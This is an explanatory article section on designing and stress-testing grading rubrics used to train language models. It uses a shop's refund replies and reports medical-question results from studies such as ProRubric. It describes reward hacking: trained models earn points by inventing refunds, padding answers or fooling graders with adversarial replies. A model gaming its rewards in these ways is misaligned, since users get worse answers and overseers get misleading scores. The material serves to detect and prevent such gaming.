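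The shop owner can run a simple version of the attack in a chat window by giving a model the rubric, the refund terms and a complaint, and asking for a reply that would earn full marks but that no decent shop would send. This automates half of Sadler's test, in which someone tries to invent poor work that is strong on every criterion. The owner then decides, in place of the verifier, whether the reply is really bad. A model may refuse to write some of these replies, as the attacker did in a side experiment by Qin and colleagues.

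Editing a good answer is an even simpler test. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes edits to a model's answers to 300 medical cases. Mentioning an extra relevant item without discussing it raised the average score by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points, about as much as rephrasing the answer changed it. The owner can take a good reply, delete the sentence the customer most needs, and have the grader score it again. If the score hardly changes, the rubric has no criterion for that sentence or gives it too little weight.

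### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose one of these tests turns up the invented refund. The owner keeps the three original criteria, worth 2, 3 and 3 points, and adds "promises a refund that the terms rule out" with a weight of −*p*. The honest reply, which had 5 of 8 points, now also earns *p* for avoiding the fault. The reply with the invented refund still has its 8 points but earns nothing more:

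honest reply = (5 + *p*) / (8 + *p*)

invented refund = 8 / (8 + *p*)

| Size of the penalty | Honest reply | Reply with an invented refund |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | 73% | 73% |
| 4 | 75% | 67% |
| 6 | 79% | 57% |

The penalty works only if it is greater than 3 points, because the false promise earns 3 points under "tells the customer what refund they will get". With a smaller penalty, making the false promise would still raise the total score.

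The calculation assumes that the grader always detects invented refunds. If it detects only half of them, replies with an invented refund average 8 + *p*/2 points before division, and the penalty has to be greater than 6. Even a penalty that large may not be enough when the shop generates many replies and sends the highest-scoring one, because a reply whose invented refund goes undetected gets full marks whatever the penalty.

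Removing the reward for the false promise is safer. The owner could change the criterion to "tells the customer correctly what refund, if any, the terms allow" and give the grader the terms. A reply that apologizes, explains that no refund is due and offers a repair then scores 8/8, and the false promise scores 5/8 without any penalty.

### Groups of criteria and failure clauses

In a weighted sum, many small successes can make up for one serious failure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that this is a main reason training on rubrics can make answers worse, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues emphasized what the rubrics left out. The paper proposes ProRubric, a method in which a language model sorts a long list of criteria into two to five groups before training. For a medical question, the groups might cover ruling out an emergency, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should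 go next.

A group earns its points only if the answer meets all of its criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, a sentence describing something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. The score is

score = Σ *W*ₖ*G*ₖ / Σ *W*ₖ

where *W*ₖ is the total weight of the criteria in group *k*, and *G*ₖ is 1 if the group passes and 0 if it fails.

The shop owner could keep the apology as a separate criterion and put the refund information and the next step in a group worth 6 points. The failure clause would be "fails if the reply promises money that the terms rule out". The table compares a reply that makes this false promise with an honest reply that explains that no refund is due and offers a repair. It assumes that a strict grader gives the honest reply no credit under the original refund criterion.

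| Rubric | Honest reply | Reply with an invented refund |
|---|---|---|
| Original criteria, added up | 5/8 | 8/8 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 2/8 | 2/8 |
| Corrected refund criterion, added up | 8/8 | 5/8 |
| Corrected refund criterion, grouped | 8/8 | 2/8 |

Grouping strengthens a criterion only if the criterion is already sound. With the original wording, the honest reply fails the group too, so the rubric no longer separates the two replies.

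*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the method by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions. It reports two scores for each version. Coverage measures how well answers meet HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness measures how well they meet separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as stating an emergency referral clearly.

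| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, more weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
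| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric raised both appropriateness and coverage compared with the weighted sum, with appropriateness rising by 10.8 points. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model trained with the weighted sum replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The model trained with ProRubric wrote about half as much and met both.

The controls help explain the improvement. Shortening answers and tripling the weight of critical criteria each recovered almost nothing. A larger weight can settle a known conflict, like the one over refunds, but it doesn't stop a model from collecting easy points on other criteria. Grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered most of what ProRubric did. The failure clauses added only about 2 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

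Asking the grader for one overall rating worked about as well as ProRubric in medicine. In science, it recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. An overall rating is the easiest option for a non-expert, who only has to tell the grader to read the whole list of criteria before scoring, but it doesn't show which criterion an answer failed.

Every version trained with one of these rubrics gave less appropriate answers than the untrained model. Points still add up across groups, so extra material can still raise the score, and the ProRubric-trained model's answers were about three times as long as the original model's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the language model that wrote ProRubric's groups, also judged the answers. It agreed with physicians slightly less than they agreed with one another (0.62 compared with 0.65). When another model wrote the groups, appropriateness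 changed by less than two points.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a stricter rule than ProRubric. They divide criteria into essential and additional ones, and give zero to any answer that fails an essential criterion. Their models improved on questions about images, but this rule was one of several changes, and their main results do not isolate its effect.

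A strict rule also makes the grader's mistakes more harmful. The grader that Yu and colleagues trained was right about 95% of criteria on ordinary answers, but it gave undeserved credit on 18% of criteria when answers were written to fool it. Without a safeguard for facts that a program can check, this rose to 21%. With the safeguard, the grader copies out what the answer says without seeing the correct value, and the program compares the two. The shop could do the same by having the grader copy out the promised amount and a program check it against the order.

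### Watching for trouble during training

A check on the original model's replies can go out of date quickly during training, so the first check during training should come early. In repeat runs of the medical experiment, training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by the end. About 60% of the loss therefore came in the first sixth of training. With ProRubric, appropriateness was still 50.3 at step 50 but ended at 35.3.

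The owner can check a rubric by holding back a few criteria. For example, they could leave "the customer would know what to do next" out of the training rubric and have a grader score it every so often. If the training score rises while this one falls, the model is probably learning to score well on the rubric in ways that serve the customer worse. But the owner wrote both sets of criteria, so anything they want but have never thought of will be missing from both.

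Comparisons without a rubric, like those by Mahmoud and colleagues, can reveal such gaps. Someone takes a set of complaints, gets a reply to each from both the original model and the current one, and hides which is which. The owner then picks the reply they would rather send. The set should include some complaints where the shop owes nothing. If the models were equally good, the original would win 15 or more of 20 comparisons only about 2% of the time, so a result like that is a good reason to stop.

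A language model may not be a reliable substitute for the owner here. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two language models compared another model's answers from before and after it was trained on the weighted sum, without seeing a rubric. On medical questions, both preferred the answers from before training, in 66% and 94% of the pairs they decided. They disagreed on science questions, where one preferred the earlier answers in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%.

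If the trained model loses the comparisons, the owner should read its losing replies and look for what they have in common. This may lead to a new criterion or a correction to an old one. The revised rubric then has to pass the earlier checks again, since fixing one problem can cause another. Training should probably resume from a copy of the model saved before the decline, so that it does not first have to undo behavior learned under the old rubric.

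Some methods revise criteria automatically, such as those described earlier that add criteria during training. Qin and colleagues mention three more from 2026, called EvoRubrics, DynamicRubric and ARCO, which adapt rubrics or graders as the model learns.

In the medical experiment, a strong penalty for moving away from the original model restored appropriateness, but the model then learned very little.

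### What the owner can do alone

No study has followed a non-expert through all of these checks. The table is therefore a judgment based on what each step requires.

| Step | What the owner can do | Where the owner needs tools or help |
|---|---|---|
| Compare grades | Grade a random sample and about ten replies to each risky kind of complaint | Running the grader on hundreds of replies |
| Attack the rubric | Ask a chatbot for bad replies that score well, and delete key sentences from good ones | Running many attacks automatically |
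| Set a penalty | Add up the points that the fault earns and choose a larger penalty | Measuring how often the grader misses the fault |
| Group the criteria | Write the groups and failure clauses in plain language, since ProRubric puts both in the text that the grader reads | Turning the grader's verdicts on groups into a training score |
| Check refund amounts | Supply the terms and decide which amounts are correct | Connecting a program to the order records |
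| Monitor training | Choose between pairs of replies and revise the criteria | Saving copies of the model, generating the pairs and restarting training |

Even tools for refining criteria can require technical help at the end. In the tool described in *EvalAssist* (2025), users who are satisfied with their criteria download a notebook of code to apply them to a larger data set. A shop owner would probably ask a developer to run the notebook, but can still read the replies the grader passed and failed.
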